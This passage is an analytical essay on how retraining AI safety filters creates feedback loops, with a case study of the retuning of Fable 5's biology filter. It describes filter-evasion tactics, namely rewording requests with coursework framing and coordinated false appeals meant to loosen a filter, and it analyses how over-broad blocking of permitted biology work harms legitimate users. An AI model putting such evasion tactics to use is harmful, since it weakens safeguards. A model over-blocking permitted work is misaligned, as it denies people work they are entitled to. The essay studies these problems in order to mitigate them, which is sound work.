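Some feedback loops stabilize. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied when this happens. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

For a filter, let θ stand for its settings and *D*(θ) for the traffic it gets once users have reacted to those settings. An operator that retrains every month on the latest traffic chooses

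θₜ₊₁ = the settings with the lowest average loss on *D*(θₜ),

where the loss is a penalty for errors. If retraining gives back the same settings, the filter has reached a stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how much the traffic can shift when the settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, so a large γ means that one setting clearly fits the data best. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. Roughly, users have to react weakly compared with how firmly the data determine the best settings.

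Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, five rounds remove at least 97% of the distance. If it is 0.9, removing 90% can take 22 rounds, which is nearly two years of monthly updates.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the best prediction is 1 when the current prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A filter could cycle in a similar way if attackers leave when it is strict. The next month's traffic would look harmless, so the operator would loosen the filter, and the attackers would return.

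A filter may perform badly even after retraining has settled. When users react weakly, the stable point is close to the best possible settings. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that this can fail when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining still converges. In one example, retraining converges to the settings with the highest loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that engineers in practice stop retraining once the updates become small enough. Small updates suggest that the filter has settled, but they don't show that it works well.

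When users react strongly, there can also be several stable points. Suppose an operator blocks a biology topic if more than 20% of the requests about it break the policy. Under a permissive filter, the topic attracts 10,000 legitimate requests and 100 violating ones a month, so about 1% are violations and the topic stays open. Under a strict filter, most biologists leave and 100 requests of each kind remain, so half are violations and the topic stays blocked. In both cases, the monthly data would support whichever filter the operator started with.

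The theory makes two optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the same filter always produces the same traffic, but a biologist who gave up on the service may not return as soon as the rule changes. It also assumes that the operator retrains on correctly labelled traffic, but a real operator has labels for only a few requests, and some of those labels are wrong.

### Users who complain and users who leave

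Users who complain loudly can get a safeguard changed within days. After AI researchers objected to Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work, Anthropic agreed to make them visible. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the company's note to developers, which promised that users would see when a request was switched to Opus 4.8 and that software connecting directly to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. He welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing this category of requests altogether. Anthropic's help page still lists the category, so the blocks remain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September release as a step towards addressing customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

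Pressure from an influential source can also make a filter stricter. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's tests had found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but before restoring access, it trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

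These episodes show that pressure changes filters, but not whether quieter users lose out as a result. Finding out would require false positive rates for each group before and after the changes.

Other users react to a block by giving up. Kireyev compared near-identical prompts and found that refusals made users less likely to continue in about half of the cases studied. Suppose half of the security requests that the invented operator would wrongly block never arrive the next month because the users have gone elsewhere. False blocks fall from 700 to 525 although the filter hasn't changed. Even if reviewers judged every block correctly, the operator would record an improvement.

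Users who keep using the product after a block may learn to reword their requests. Anthropic advises on its help page that editing a blocked message before retrying often helps. But an engineer who sees the reworded request succeed may conclude that the block did little harm. An operator can estimate how common rewording is by searching for blocked requests that the same user followed with a similar one, say within an hour.

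A filter's clues can also become less reliable when people reword requests to get past it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to look less risky, without becoming any more likely to repay. By analogy, if requests that mention a course assignment get through more often, attackers will start mentioning one. The phrase will then stop distinguishing students from attackers, and retraining may make the filter block both. The simulation itself covered credit scoring, so it doesn't show that this happens with safety filters.

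### Labels that build in mistakes

One especially damaging shortcut is to treat every block that nobody overturned as correct. The invented operator would then train its next filter on 1,460 supposed violations, of which 660 (45%) were legitimate requests. Those 660 include 345 of the 350 wrongly blocked security questions, so the new filter would learn to block more questions like them.

Ensign and colleagues point out the same gap in hiring, where an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. The Spanish lender's random loans showed that such gaps can hide mistakes. It is less clear how much the gap harms AI filters, partly because reviewers can still read a blocked request.

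Habitual approvals can loosen rules in the same way. Suppose an operator stops asking about a type of command once 20 users in a row have approved it. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a dangerous type of command has a 5% chance of losing its prompt. Testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts had a 95% approval rate, which would raise the chance to 36%. Once the prompt is gone, users can't correct the mistake by refusing the command. This tuning rule is hypothetical, and its closest real equivalent is the allow rules that Claude Code users write for themselves.

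Attackers could loosen the filter by filing false appeals. Suppose a group disguises malware requests as coursework and appeals against 200 blocks. If reviewers wrongly pass 10% of violating requests, they will grant 20 of these appeals. Honest security users won five, so attackers would account for four fifths of the successful security appeals. A filter retrained on those appeals would become more permissive toward the wording that the attackers use. False appeals can most easily outnumber honest ones in groups that rarely appeal.

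Companies plan for this kind of attack. Pal and colleagues limit how many examples any one source can contribute to the production samples behind Uber's filter, remove duplicates, and record where each example came from. The limit works well against one busy account, but less well when an attack is spread across 200 accounts that seem unrelated.

Finally, a filter trained on a similar model's verdicts can keep the mistakes that the two models share. Suppose a filter makes 700 false blocks a month, and a judge model agrees with 200 of them and labels the other 500 as mistakes. The operator retrains the filter on the judge's verdicts and eliminates those 500. The judge now finds no false blocks, so further retraining changes nothing. The measured error rate is zero, but the filter still wrongly blocks 200 legitimate requests a month. There is good evidence that models share mistakes, but this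 account of how retraining affects them is only an inference.

Uber guards against this by hiding the filter's decision from its judge model and arranging independent checks of the cases where the two disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. Checking only the disagreements would miss all 200 shared mistakes, because the filter and the judge agree in those cases.

### The retuning of Fable 5's biology filter

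Fable 5's biology filter is an unusually well-documented example of a company retuning a filter after launch. In its launch announcement of 9 June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back to Opus 4.8. Earlier filters had covered only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

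Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, so it chose to block almost all biology and accept many false positives. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution (the rules that separate permitted from restricted content) and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company gave feedback on the changes. The team then used the new rules to create training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing.

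This process has an advantage over tuning on appeals, because experts can think of harmless uses that nobody has complained about. Anthropic had also begun keeping all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days, partly to find false positives. But it also asks users on its help page to report wrongly blocked requests, and says there that these reports help narrow the safeguards.

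The 85% is a drop in fallbacks, not all of which were mistakes. For example, suppose fallbacks fell from 1,000 to 150 after the update. If the 850 requests no longer blocked were all legitimate, false blocks fell by at least 85%, from 1,000 to 150 if all the remaining fallbacks are mistakes and from 850 to zero if none are. But the update may also have let through some requests that it should have blocked. If 200 of the 850 were violating requests and all the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, false blocks fell by 81%, from 800 to 150, and 200 more violating requests now get through.

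The figure is therefore good evidence that false blocks fell sharply, as long as the update didn't let through a great many requests that should have stayed blocked. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier became more accurate, because the rules changed as well. Fallbacks would also have dropped if Anthropic had only exempted everyday health questions. Anthropic says that the filter now blocks a narrower band of harmless requests and that the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. To separate the effects of these two changes, reviewers would have to judge both classifiers' blocks under both sets of rules.

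The result could differ in live traffic because users react to the filter. Biologists who gave up in June wouldn't appear in a test on July's requests. If the looser filter brings them back, they may ask more questions near the boundary, and fallbacks could rise again without the filter getting any worse.

An overall figure also doesn't show which users benefited. People who ask about symptoms or lab results should see far fewer blocks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, though now to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The policy restricts this work deliberately, so a virologist developing a vaccine might be blocked every day and none of those blocks would count as false positives.

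### Ways to weaken the loop

The most useful protection is to keep the evidence for changing a filter separate from the evidence for judging it. Pal and colleagues let signals from live traffic start an investigation but never automatically change an active policy. They use one pool of examples to propose changes and separate pools to test them, and they keep near-duplicates and variants of the same attack in the same pool. Software can group errors and draft a new policy, but it can't alter the labels or approve its own proposal. A person must review every policy before it goes live.

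Suppose reviewers find 140 false blocks in a sample of 300. Engineers write exceptions that fix all 140 but only a third of the 560 false blocks outside the sample. If they retest the filter on the same sample, it will seem to make no false blocks. A fresh sample would show that about 373 remain.

The operator should therefore draw a new random sample every month and never tune on it. If it can do only 300 reviews and reserves half of them for this sample, the margin of error grows from 76 blocks to about 114. That would still be accurate enough to expose the neglected security rule in the appeals example. But the sample can't reveal mistakes that users no longer run into because they got discouraged and stopped asking or left. To find those, the operator could replay a fixed set of harmless prompts, track how many people still ask about each subject, or survey customers who left.

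Keeping old labels can help too. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. It also converged faster in the paper's experiments, but the stable point may still be a poor one. Old labels also give an operator some evidence about users who have since left, though reviewers have to judge those requests again if the policy has changed.

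An operator that keeps releasing a small random sample of blocked requests continues to get evidence about every kind of request it is willing to release. At a rate of 1%, the invented operator would release about 180 requests a year, of which about 96 would be violations. After a year, it could estimate the share of its blocks that are wrong to within about seven percentage points. These estimates would come too slowly to guide monthly changes, but they could reveal a mistake that has lasted for years.

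Random release is unsuitable for biological weapons, which is unfortunate because operators block most broadly on dangerous subjects. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards, could supply some of the missing evidence, but only about people who pass its checks.

The operator also needs limits on both false blocks and misses, because it could eliminate false blocks by blocking nothing, or misses by blocking everything. Uber tests every new policy against thresholds for both security and usefulness. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, adding a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones raised the share of attacks caught from 97.0% to 99.2%, but also raised the false positive rate from 3.6% to 8.2%.

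In the appeals example, relaxing the medical rule leads to 260 misses, so an operator with a limit of 250 would have to reject the change or narrow it. In practice, operators can rarely count misses that precisely, so they would have to rely partly on a fixed set of attack prompts. They should also set a limit for each rule, because a total of 400 false blocks might be acceptable even when 350 from the security rule alone are not.

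Staged rollout limits the damage from a bad change. Uber runs each new policy in shadow mode, then enforces it for a limited share of traffic, and restores the old one if something goes wrong. An operator that chooses the first users at random can also separate the filter's effect from other changes in traffic. Relaxing the medical rule for a random 10% of users should reduce their false blocks from about 70 a month to 40, a drop that reviewers could detect if the mistakes aren't concentrated among a few people.

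A short trial will miss slower reactions, however, since attackers may need weeks to find a gap and discouraged users may take months to return. Anthropic's biology update also arrived in stages, first in its own apps and developer platform and later through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. But customers choose their platform, so comparing platforms wouldn't isolate the update's effect.

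The case for giving exceptions expiry dates rests mainly on argument. Exceptions tend to accumulate because users complain about wrong blocks but have little reason to report a rule that is too lenient. An expiry date forces the operator to reconsider each one. But discarding old decisions isn't enough by itself. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each round, and the officer still ended up in one district.

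When an exception expires, the operator should have reviewers judge a random sample of the requests the exception let through before deciding whether to renew it. If the operator instead renews every exception that nobody has complained about, it will keep nearly all of them, including any that attackers obtained with false appeals.
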